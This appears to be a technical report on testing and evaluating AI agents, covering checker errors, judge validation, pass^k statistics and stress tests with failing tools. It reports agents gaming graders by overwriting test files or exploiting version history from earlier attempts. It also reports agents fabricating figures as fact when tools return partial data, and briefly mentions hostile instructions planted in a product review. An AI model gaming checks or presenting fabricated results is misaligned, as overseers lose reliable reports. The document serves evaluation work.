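In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was still scored as a failure. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. On AssistantBench, search errors and CAPTCHAs made some tasks impossible.

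With 150 runs, the 95% interval for the overall rate is 10% to 22%. The rate also depends on who labels the runs. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, it ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% across the four sets of labels. Dong and colleagues sampled only recorded failures, so their study does not measure the rate of wrongly passed runs.

The 2025 checklist for agent benchmarks contains evidence that graders sometimes pass incorrect results. Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had grading flaws. The table shows some of the effects on scores.

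| Benchmark | Effect | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing scores 38% | Some requests are impossible, and leaving the database unchanged counts as success |
| SWE-Lancer | An agent can score 100% without solving anything | It can overwrite the test files |
| KernelBench | Scores about 31 points too high | Test inputs vary in their values but not in shape or memory layout |
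| WebArena | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high | Loose text matching and an unvalidated model judge |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Score 28 points too low for one agent | Websites had changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks |

An agent that did nothing scored higher than an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Leaving the database alone is the right outcome when a customer asks to change a ticket that cannot be changed. But the checker cannot distinguish an agent that looked up the rule and refused from one that never read the request.

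These figures describe the benchmarks as they were in 2025 and are not typical error rates for checkers. Several show what an agent could exploit rather than how often ordinary agents passed when they should have failed.

When a judge disagrees with a benchmark's official checker, the checker may be wrong. *VeriCUA* (2026) reports that its judge passed 28 OSWorld runs that the benchmark had failed, and that the benchmark was wrong in about 18 of them. A second model, rather than people, audited the benchmark's labels, so the count of 18 is tentative.

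Repeating the run does little to correct for a faulty checker. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) sampled eight answers to each mathematics problem from a small model. The checker's errors on the eight answers had a correlation of 0.53. By the formula for judges, the eight answers therefore gave as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent answers would. Errors repeated most when the checker had to parse fractions, square roots or other structured expressions. A checker that cannot parse a correct answer in one form will probably reject that form again.

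### Validating a check against human labels

Before relying on a check, a team should test it on runs of its own agent. The first tests need no labelling because the right verdict is obvious. A check for the refund task should pass a hand-written correct run and fail an agent that does nothing, one that refunds $100 and one that refunds $85 on the wrong order.

Next, people label a sample of real runs, and the team compares their labels with the check's verdicts. The labellers need to see the evidence that decides the question, here the database and the current policy. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from their audit, the number of wrongly rejected runs identified fell from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other.

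Labellers should not see the check's verdict before making their own judgements. In the study of the Universal Verifier, annotators changed 16.6% of their judgements after reading the verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure. Some of these changes probably corrected oversights, but agreement reached this way is not an independent measure of the verifier's accuracy. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a reviewer who could see the automatic labels confirmed all of them in a single step for 67 of 90 runs.

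The sample has to include both accepted and rejected runs. For *CUA-Universe* (2026), three annotators relabelled 30 accepted and 30 rejected runs from each of 16 applications without seeing the judge's scores. Of the 480 accepted runs, 475 were full successes, as were 25 of the 480 rejected runs (5.2%). The share of successful runs that the judge rejected is a different rate, which depends on how many runs it accepted and rejected overall. If it had accepted 800 of 1,000 runs, it would have rejected only about 10 of some 802 successful ones, or 1.3%. A team must weight the two samples by these overall counts before it uses the rates in the formula for accepted errors.

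A poor check can still have high overall agreement with human labels. One detector in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* recorded whether an agent had really verified its work. People answered "no" for 75 of 81 runs, so a detector that always answered "no" would have agreed with them 93% of the time. The actual detector's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.29. Both measures can be high when the criteria are explicit, as in *iPrefBench* (2026), which reports 97% agreement and a κ of 0.94 for its judge on 100 runs of phone agents.

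The share of errors that a check catches is often the least certain figure, because a good agent produces few errors to test the check on. If the sample contains 20 wrong outputs and the check catches 16, the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from about 58% to 92%. In the earlier example, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong could then be from 0.9% to 4.7%. Adding known errors to correct runs gives a larger sample, but artificial errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

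A team that uses a judge to compare versions of an agent should also calculate each version's success rate twice, once from the human labels and once from the judge's verdicts. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) measures how far the two rates differ and whether they rank the agents in the same order. A judge that rejects 30% of every version's good runs makes all the versions look worse but may still rank them correctly, while a judge that is lenient towards a particular model may rank them incorrectly.

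The team has to repeat the validation whenever it changes the agent, the judge or the rules they work under. When Advani trained the word classifier on runs by 2024 models and tested it on runs by newer models, its AUROC was only about 0.7.

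## What can a set of tests establish, and how many runs does it need?

A check evaluates one run. A test set combines many tasks with their checks, so a team can estimate how often an agent succeeds, find which part fails and notice when a change makes the agent worse. The results apply only to the kinds of tasks in the set, and their precision depends on the number of tasks and runs.

### Tests of single components

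The smallest tests cover one part of the agent at a time. The refund agent could have these three:

- Retrieval: a search for "refund for opened goods" must return this year's policy and leave out last year's.
- Tool call: given the order and the current policy, the model must call the refund tool with the right order number and $85.
- Memory write: after reading the policy, the agent must save a note that includes the 15% fee.

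The retrieval test would have exposed the fault in the refund run without running the whole agent.

Developers can also test the harness without the real model. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes replacing the model with a stand-in that always gives the same reply, such as a request to refund $85, and then checking the trace to see what the harness did with it. The result no longer varies from run to run, but the test can't show whether the real model would give that reply. The paper supports the method with case studies but does not measure how much it helps.

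Tests of tool calls can be too easy if every earlier step in the context is correct. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) therefore scores each call twice, once after a correct history and once after the agent's own history. The difference between the two scores shows how much the agent's own mistakes worsen its later calls.

Narrow tests also help explain changes in an overall score. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026), Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman describe developers who run a large benchmark, see the score move by a few percentage points and have no idea why. Mullen and Gunderman recommend adding tests for specific behaviours expected of the agent.

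### Tests of whole runs

An agent can fail even when every component passes its own test. A whole-run test starts from a prepared state, lets the agent work and examines the result. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays a customer with hidden instructions. A run passes if the final database matches the expected one and the agent's messages contain the required information. For example, one customer wants to return a water bottle and asks how much she can save in each of two ways, so the agent has to mention both amounts.

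This works only if each task has a single correct end state. If the instructions omit the payment method, the simulated customer may choose a different card each time. To find such gaps, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined the tasks with low success rates. Other researchers later found faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

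Anthropic's guidance of January 2026 says that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a run of a task, and that the team should have a reference solution that passes every check. If a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is probably broken. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, partly because the checker rejected "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed such faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

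The set also needs requests the agent should decline. If every test customer deserves a refund, an agent that refunds everyone passes every test. Anthropic had this problem when it tested web search. It needed both questions that required a search and questions the model should answer from memory.

Each run should start from a clean copy of the environment. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by looking through the version history left by earlier attempts.

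### Forbidden actions and past failures

A test of a forbidden action passes if the agent does not take that action. The refund agent, for example, must not open other customers' orders, or pay before verifying the customer's identity. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) found such tests in open-source agents. Tests for the browser agent browser-use check that prohibited websites stay blocked even if somebody adds login text to the address to get past the filter. Tests for Google's Gemini CLI check that it avoids destructive commands.

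If ordinary code blocks an action, a test can show that the block works for a given input, whatever the model outputs. If only the model's judgement prevents the action, the model may act differently on the next run, so tests can only measure how often it takes the action.

In Anthropic's example refund test, the agent has to verify the customer's identity, refund at most $100 and send a confirmation. Like the price cap discussed earlier, the $100 limit would not stop the refund run's mistaken $100 payment. Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers did not expect. The test should check the order of steps only where a rule requires one, such as verifying identity before making a payment.

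A regression test checks that an old failure has not returned. To make a regression test from the refund run, the shop would put both the old and current policy pages in the test's document store, submit the request for the opened headphones and check that the refund is $85. Without the old page, the test could pass even if the search still ranked outdated documents above current ones.

Anthropic separates regression tests, which an agent should pass nearly every time, from capability tests, which should start with a low success rate to leave room for improvement. A capability test can join the regression set once the agent passes it reliably. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures a great start, because early changes to an agent often have effects large enough for a small set to detect. This advice comes from the company's experience with its own products and customers,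 not from a controlled comparison.

Running the whole set after every change can be expensive. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) tested 14 methods that use only information about the tasks to choose a subset. A method that covers different categories of input had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks when estimating the success rate from 20% of the tasks. No method was best at both estimating success and exposing failures, so a team may need a different subset for each purpose.

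### What people add

People can find failures that the automated tests don't cover by reading traces and using the agent without a script. A tester of the refund agent might change her mind halfway through, ask about two orders at once or claim that an employee has already promised a full refund. Any failure she finds can become an automated test. The failure rate in her conversations is not an estimate of the rate for customers, because she is looking for failures.

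Reading runs also reveals faults in the tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from short questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. An audit removed 115 of the 251 groups of related questions that people could solve, because of problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task. Anthropic does not take a score at face value until somebody has read some of the traces, though it warns that reading them is slow and that judgments may vary between reviewers or when a reviewer is tired.

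People also have to decide what counts as good enough. The video-editing company Descript, for example, tests whether its agent avoids breaking things, does what the user asked and does it well.

Numerical thresholds should account for chance. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) requires a task success rate of 80% from an agent that normally reaches 92% to 95%. The margin prevents a few unlucky runs from blocking a release, but it can also hide a real decline. If the test set had 50 independent questions and the agent's true success rate fell to 85%, the agent would still pass about 88% of the time.

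### What open-source developers test

In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected tests from 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications built with them. They read a sample of 377 tests from the frameworks and 382 from the applications, and recorded which part of the agent each covered.

| Part under test | Frameworks | Applications |
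|---|---|---|
| Tools, databases and data processing | 29.7% | 39.0% |
| The language model | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Prompts | about 1% | about 1% |

So developers put most of their effort into the parts that behave predictably. Hasan and colleagues consider this partly sensible, but they call the lack of prompt tests a blind spot because a model update can change how the model responds to an old prompt.

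The researchers counted only Python functions that follow the usual naming rules for tests, so the shares would omit evaluations that a team keeps in separate scripts or data files. The column for applications also mostly describes ten projects, which supplied about 70% of the application tests, a proportion the sample kept.

Dai and colleagues counted how many of 157 popular open-source agent projects had each kind of test in May 2026. They found that 87% had conventional software tests, 61% had tests related to security or safety, and 50% had evaluations, benchmarks or adversarial tests. Only eight (5%) had tests against hostile instructions and similar attacks. These counts don't measure the quality of the tests.

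Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined how thoroughly the tests of ten widely used agents cover the harness code that handles the model's output. The tests ran 44% of the lines on average, from 5% for RD-Agent to 93% for Kimi Code. When the researchers put small artificial errors in the code, the tests detected 34% of them. Their test-generating program then found 122 bugs in the agents, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time of the paper. So even the predictable parts of popular agents have considerable gaps in their tests.

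### Estimating pass^k

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance of success in all *k* attempts at a task, and average it over the tasks in a test. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. With six successes in eight runs, there are 70 groups of four, and 15 of them contain no failure. The estimate of pass^4 is therefore 15/70, or about 21%.

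Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives 0.75⁴, or about 32%, but this method's estimates are too high on average. An agent that succeeds half the time has a true pass^2 of 25%. In two runs, it succeeds zero times with probability ¼, once with probability ½ and twice with probability ¼. Squaring the observed rate in these cases gives 0, 0.25 or 1, with an average of 37.5%, while the formula above gives 0, 0 or 1, with an average of 25%.

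The formula requires at least *k* runs per task, and it gives zero whenever fewer than *k* runs succeed, even though the true probability may be higher. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the same point about pass@k, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts, which is estimated as zero when no run succeeds.

An agent needs a very high success rate to succeed many times in a row. If it succeeds in 90% of attempts, it has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. To have a 90% chance of doing so, it would have to succeed in 98.7% of attempts.

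Two agents with the same average success can also differ greatly in pass^k. Suppose a test has two tasks.

| | Task A | Task B | Average success | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 100% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Second agent | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |

The first agent is dependable on one task, so its developers know to look for the problem in the other. The second may fail at either task on any run.

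This advantage disappears if each of eight customers is equally likely to bring task A or task B. The chance that all eight get the right result is then 0.75⁸, or 10%, for both agents. Pass^k measures how reliably an agent handles repeats of the same request, so it is most relevant when a customer or a scheduled job makes that request many times.

### How consistent are the models of 2026?

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business workflow tasks, running each task 20 times. Four of the models could complete many more tasks occasionally than they could complete reliably.

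| Model | At least one success in 20 | Success in all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra came second with 46.9%, although it was fifth in single-attempt success (58.3%). A team that picked a model by average success alone could therefore choose a less dependable one.

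The figures for success in all 20 runs are somewhat too high because the paper uses the simpler estimate, which raises observed rates to a power. GPT-5.2 actually succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%.

Other tests give higher figures, partly because they require fewer successes in a row. *GRADUS* (2026) reports that on τ2-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 90% of single runs and had a pass^3 of 82%. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.2 were 86% and 76%. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), the best combination of model and harness, Claude Opus 5 with OpenHands, reached a pass^3 of 78.8% on engineering simulations. That test had only 17 tasks, so the figure is uncertain.

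A low pass^k can result from persistent failure as well as inconsistency. On one type of task in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the failures recurred across attempts. Developers need to count the successes on each task to tell persistent failures from occasional ones.

Models occasionally get simple questions wrong, even without tools or long runs. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 current models groups of four similar questions and estimated the chance that a model would answer every question in a group correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in all. The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single answers, but got all 16 right in only 86% of groups on average. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 97% would have given about 61%, so the mistakes must have been concentrated in certain questions. The researchers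 selected questions that at least one recent model sometimes got wrong, so these results are worse than they would be for ordinary simple questions.

More capable models are not necessarily more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so they vary more between runs.

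### When no run has failed

A clean record does not prove that an agent never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent has no failures in n runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 runs, the bound is about 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but a rate above 1% would produce no failures in 300 runs less than 5% of the time. If one of the 300 runs had failed, the bound would be about 1.6%.

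| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For a shop that handles 10,000 refunds a month, a 1% failure rate would mean 100 wrong refunds. A test of twenty runs has an 82% chance of missing a failure that happens 1% of the time. It gives little assurance about rarer and more serious failures, such as disclosing a customer's bank details, so it is better to block those actions in code, where possible, than to try to show by repeated runs that the model never takes them.

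The bound also assumes that the checker notices every failure and that the test tasks resemble real requests.

### Repeated runs are not new tasks

The rule of three applies only to independent runs. Suppose the shop runs ten tasks 30 times each and sees no failures in the 300 runs. If 10% of its customers make a kind of request that the agent always gets wrong, ten randomly chosen tasks will include none of these requests with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Running the same ten tasks more often does not change this probability. With 300 different tasks, the shop would almost certainly discover the problem.

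The formula used earlier for judges with correlated errors also applies here. If the results of two runs of the same task have a correlation ρ, then *m* runs on each of *T* tasks give about as much information on average success as

*T* × *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With ten tasks, 30 runs of each and ρ = 0.5, this comes to about 19. Even an unlimited number of runs would be worth no more than 20.

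The data in *One Success Isn't Reliability* show the same effect. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46.3% of its 10,140 runs, 20 on each of 507 tasks. If the runs had been independent, the margin of error would have been about 1 percentage point. The paper instead estimates the margin by repeatedly drawing tasks at random, keeping all 20 results of each task together, and recalculating the success rate. This gives a 95% interval from 43.1% to 49.4%, a margin of about 3.2 points.

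A single run of each task would have given a margin of error of about 4.3 points, so the other 19 runs improved the estimate of average success only a little, but they were needed to measure consistency. A team should therefore add tasks to better estimate average success, and add runs to learn how dependable the agent is on each task.

Results on different tasks can also be correlated, so Kelly and colleagues resample whole groups of similar questions. Anthropic warns that a shared fault in the test environment, such as too little memory, can make many runs fail together.

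### Comparing two versions

Developers usually want to know whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. Running both on the same tasks prevents differences in task difficulty from skewing the comparison. Only the tasks where their results differ help decide which version is better. In this invented example, each version attempts 100 tasks once.

| | First comparison | Second comparison |
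|---|---|---|
| Both versions succeed | 79 | 70 |
| Only the old version succeeds | 1 | 10 |
| Only the new version succeeds | 9 | 18 |
| Neither succeeds | 11 | 2 |

In both comparisons, the old version succeeds on 80 tasks and the new one on 88. If the change had made no difference, each task on which their results differed would be equally likely to favour either version. A split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would then occur about 2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 10 about 18% of the time. The first comparison is therefore fairly good evidence of an improvement, while the difference in the second could easily be due to chance. In the second, the developers should also look at the ten tasks that only the old version completed, because the average can rise even when the new version introduces failures.

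With several runs per task, the team can calculate the difference in success rate for each task and average these differences. If the differences have standard deviation *s* across *T* tasks, the standard error of the average is *s*/√*T*. Running each task more times doesn't increase *T*, so it reduces the standard error only by making each difference less noisy.

Small test sets can detect only large changes. If two versions of an agent are tested on separate sets of independent tasks, each version needs about 20 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 90% to 50%, and about 200 for a drop from 90% to 80%. Testing both versions on the same tasks usually reduces these numbers. These estimates support Anthropic's advice that 20 to 50 tasks are enough at first and that mature agents need larger sets.

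Regression tests have the opposite problem, because even an unchanged agent will sometimes fail one. If it passes each of 50 tests 98% of the time, at least one will fail in 64% of test rounds. Repeating a failed test until it passes can hide a real decline. If developers allow three attempts, a task whose success rate has fallen to 50% will still pass 87.5% of the time.

It is safer to fix the number of additional runs in advance and give both versions the same number. *AgentAssay* (2026) offers an alternative that needs fewer runs. Its sequential test evaluates the evidence after each run and stops once the evidence clearly favours either "unchanged" or "worse". Because the developers set the stopping rule beforehand and it applies in both directions, they cannot stop at the first result they like.

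## How are agents stress-tested?

The tests described so far mostly give the agent clear requests and working tools. Real customers phrase requests in unexpected ways, and real tools time out or return wrong data. A stress test introduces such problems on purpose and measures how much worse the agent does.

### Designing a stress test

The tester takes tasks that the agent normally completes, changes one condition by a known amount, and runs each task several times with and without the change. The main measures are the drop in success rate, the rate of harmful actions, and the share of affected runs in which the agent recovers. Each condition tests different parts of the agent.

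| Condition | Example for the refund agent | Part mainly tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded request | "Unsealed" instead of "opened" | Prompt, retrieval |
| Changed tool descriptions | One tool handles both lookups and refunds | Prompt, reasoning |
| Open tool failure | The order lookup times out | Reasoning, harness |
| Empty or wrong result | The policy search returns nothing | Retrieval, reasoning |
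| Missing or contradictory information | Two policy pages give different fees | Retrieval, memory, reasoning |
| Hostile instructions | A product review tells the agent to pay someone else | Prompt, reasoning |
| Long run | The customer asks about 20 orders in turn | Memory |
| Heavy load | The payment service limits the number of requests | Harness |

The unchanged runs are essential because agents' results vary even without a fault. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63% of the time. When a tool timed out once, the final state matched that of a fault-free run 60% of the time. A tester who assumed that fault-free runs always match would blame the timeout for the entire 40% mismatch, although fault-free runs already differ from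 each other 37% of the time.

Choosing tasks because the agent completed them once causes a similar mistake. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of completing each of 100 tasks. It will complete about 70 in the first round and, if the tester reruns only those, about 49 in the second, even though nothing has changed. The tester should therefore choose the tasks first, then measure the normal success rate on fresh runs.

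A fault rate, like an agent's own error rate, has a larger effect on longer runs. If each tool call fails independently 10% of the time, a run of two calls has a 19% chance of at least one failure, and a run of 20 calls has an 88% chance. A long task can therefore look fragile only because it gives faults more chances to occur. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) makes comparisons easier by planning its faults in advance, so that testers can repeat them exactly.

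Whether the fault lasts also matters. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) points out that if a tool returns wrong data only once, an agent can get the right data through an ordinary retry without having suspected an error. Such a test overstates how well the agent checks its results.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency (four measures): whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same.
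- Robustness (three): how well success holds up when tools fail, when data formats and tool interfaces change, and when the request is reworded.
- Predictability (three): whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher on successful tasks than on failed ones, and a score that combines the two.
- Safety (two): the share of tasks without a rule violation, and the severity of the violations that occur.

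Each robustness measure is a ratio with a maximum of 1:

robustness = min(success under stress / normal success, 1)

An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 72% under stress scores 0.9, as does one that falls from 20% to 18%, so a developer needs both success rates as well as the ratio. Capping the score at 1 also biases it slightly downward. Chance drops under stress lower the score, but chance gains can't raise it above 1, so even an unaffected agent will score below 1 on average.

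To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after every task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. A shop could use such ratings to send doubtful refunds to an employee, but only if the agent is less confident about the refunds it gets wrong. Recent models' average confidence matches their average success rate much better than earlier models' did. But on GAIA, a test of web research and file tasks, their confidence ratings were not noticeably better at separating successes from failures.

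The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, which ranges from 0.25 to 1. If 2% of tasks involve a violation of the highest severity, the score is still 0.98. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because a good average can hide rare but serious harm.

Most of the 15 models scored close to 1 when tools failed, and the researchers concluded that models handle technical failures gracefully. Their test is too mild to support this strongly. It makes 20% of calls fail, but according to the published pseudocode, the software around the tool then tries up to three times by itself, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent would receive a fault in only

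0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

of calls. In a run of ten calls, it would have about a 19% chance of meeting any fault at all. In addition, 90% of the faults are open errors such as timeouts, which agents rarely overlook.

### Rewording requests and redesigning tools

*ReliabilityBench* tested how agents handle reworded requests on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A reworded request counts as equivalent if it should lead to the same end state, whatever steps the agent takes. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original requests and in 88.1% with the most heavily changed ones. That model is now old, and the changes went beyond rewording to include irrelevant details and corrections in the middle of the request, which make a task harder.

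Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each request with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most leading models performed almost as well as before on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA. The researchers suggest that a misreading does less harm on τ-bench because the choice of tools is narrow, whereas on GAIA it can start the agent on the wrong web search.

Rewording a task can also make it easier by accident. One original question in their paper asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One reworded version mentions France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work them out. A tester should check that every version requires the same steps.

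Tool descriptions can matter far more than the wording of requests. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote the tools for 2,748 simulated tasks in up to 32 ways, by merging, splitting or renaming them, or by spreading one action over several calls. A program translated every call back into the original action, so each version allowed the same actions and end states. Across 11 models, success rates ranged from 0% to 97%. The table shows some results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with and without a prompt sentence explaining how to call the tools.

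| Tool design | Success | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Original tools | 77% | not tested |
| Arguments in a different order | 78% | 79% |
| All tools in a domain merged into one | 36% | 64% |
| Each action split into opening, filling in and committing a transaction | 28% | 34% |
| Agent must look up a tool's format before using it | 7% | 52% |

Newer models were more robust, but the scores of GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash still varied by 32 points each between designs. On three existing benchmarks, merging or regrouping the tools lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by 26 to 67 points.

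These results are consistent with the high scores for changed interfaces in Rabanser and colleagues' study, which mainly changed the spelling of field names and the format of dates. Liu and colleagues also found that such surface changes did little harm to most models. The damage came from regrouping tools and from requiring several dependent calls. Some of it occurred because an action that takes several calls instead of one gives the agent more chances to make a mistake.

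A developer can choose between tool designs without a full test. Running about 100 of the agent's own tasks on each design produced nearly the same ranking as running all 2,748 (rank correlation 0.81). Testing with simple instructions generated from the tool descriptions predicted the ranking less well, because models often used a tool correctly on its own but not within a longer task. Better tools can also improve an agent. Song and colleagues raised average success by 6.7% to 12.5% by changing only the tools and the information they return.

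### Tools that fail openly and tools that return wrong data

Kraishan injected one fault per run and had a model judge whether the agent treated the tool's result as a problem. Agents did so in 91% of runs when the tool returned an error message, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number 20% to 60% off. They also did so in 27% of cases where the tool worked correctly, so the 59% overstates how many wrong values they detected.

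Little of this was visible in the final state of the database. Runs with a wrong value ended in the same state as a fault-free run about as often as two fault-free runs ended in the same state. If an agent only reads the wrong value, the value affects what it tells the user but not the database.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models 30 tasks with real files, databases and command-line tools. They graded each final answer as correct, a fabrication or an honest failure. A fabrication is a wrong or unsupported answer that the agent presents as fact. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

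In one experiment, the researchers changed only what the faulty tool returned. The fault occurred at the same point in the same tasks each time.

| Tool result | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Message that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents produced about twice as many fabrications when a call returned partial data as when it was openly refused. In 91% of the main experiment's runs with incomplete or garbled data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that agents usually fabricate because they never notice the problem, rather than because they run out of ideas after many retries.

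These models are small or older, but stronger ones have the same weakness. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, on workflows from online retail. Every model received the same record of earlier steps, except that the final tool result was either a correct value, a plausible wrong value or a visible failure. Success rates were 72% to 83% with the correct value, 51% to 56% with the visible failure and 28% to 40% with the wrong value. By design, calling the tool again would have returned the correct value.

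The models noticed the wrong value in only 21% to 34% of runs, much less often than in Kraishan's experiment. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues count an error as noticed only if the agent also tries to do something about it. They also chose wrong values that looked plausible in context. Their models continued from earlier steps they had not chosen, which may have made them less likely to question the results.

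Agents that notice an error do not always recover from it. Agents completed 66% of the tasks when they noticed the wrong value and called the tool again, compared with 39% when they noticed it but did not repeat the call. Some agents retrieved the correct value and later replaced it with their own assumption.

Simple instructions do little to protect agents from wrong data. When Kraishan told two models to check every result, they detected no more wrong values than before. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value. The fabrication rate fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but it did not fall when a tool returned partial data. A second model, supported by programs that checked the answer against the tool results, lowered the overall rate to 10.8%. With partial data the rate was still 32.1%, because the answer agreed with the incomplete data the agent had received.

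It is unclear how much written reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from reasoning before they acted, fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults 9 points less often than ordinary models from the same families. The two comparisons differ because Kraishan's models were trained separately, so they can differ in more than their reasoning.

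### Could the agent have known?

An agent that believes a false result may have ignored contrary evidence or never seen any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases. In one test, an airline's booking tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it had not. The agent could discover this by reopening the reservation.

Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 17 of these, they had already seen the unchanged reservation, so they relied on the report despite the evidence. In the other 84, they failed to check the reservation first, which needs a different fix. They saw it in 27 of those runs only after relying on the report, for example by telling the customer that the flight was changed, and never saw it in the remaining 57.

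Agents differed greatly in how often they reopened the reservation. GPT-5.6 Luna reopened it in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report in only one. DeepSeek V4 Pro never reopened it in 30 runs and relied on the report every time. When He and colleagues removed a cue in the interface to read the reservation again, reliance on the false report rose from 76 of the 115 runs they compared to all 115. Developers can add such cues to their own tools with little effort.

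### An empty search in the refund task

Suppose the shop tests what its agent does when the policy search returns nothing. It runs the same 200 refund requests under three conditions, with 0%, 10% and 30% of searches returning empty results. The agent normally searches twice per request and may search again after an empty result. All these figures are invented.

| Searches that return nothing | Runs with an empty result | Correct refund | Passed to an employee | Wrong refund |
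|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 184 | 8 | 8 |
| 10% | 38 | 168 | 15 | 17 |
| 30% | 102 | 141 | 24 | 35 |

The success rate falls from 92% to 84% and then to 70.5% because more runs get an empty result. The agent copes with empty results equally well at the 10% and 30% levels. In the traces, it paid the correct refund in half of the affected runs at each level (19 of 38 and 51 of 102).

The rise in wrong refunds is more worrying than the fall in success. If 30% of searches returned nothing, the agent would make 27 more wrong refunds than normal but pass only 16 more cases to an employee. The agent often guesses when it should stop, so the shop could block refunds in code until a search has returned a policy.

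The shop can also estimate how much empty search results would lower the agent's success rate in normal use. If 1% of searches return nothing, about 2% of runs will get an empty result. The success rate of those runs would fall from 92% to 50%, so the overall rate would drop by about 0.8 percentage points.

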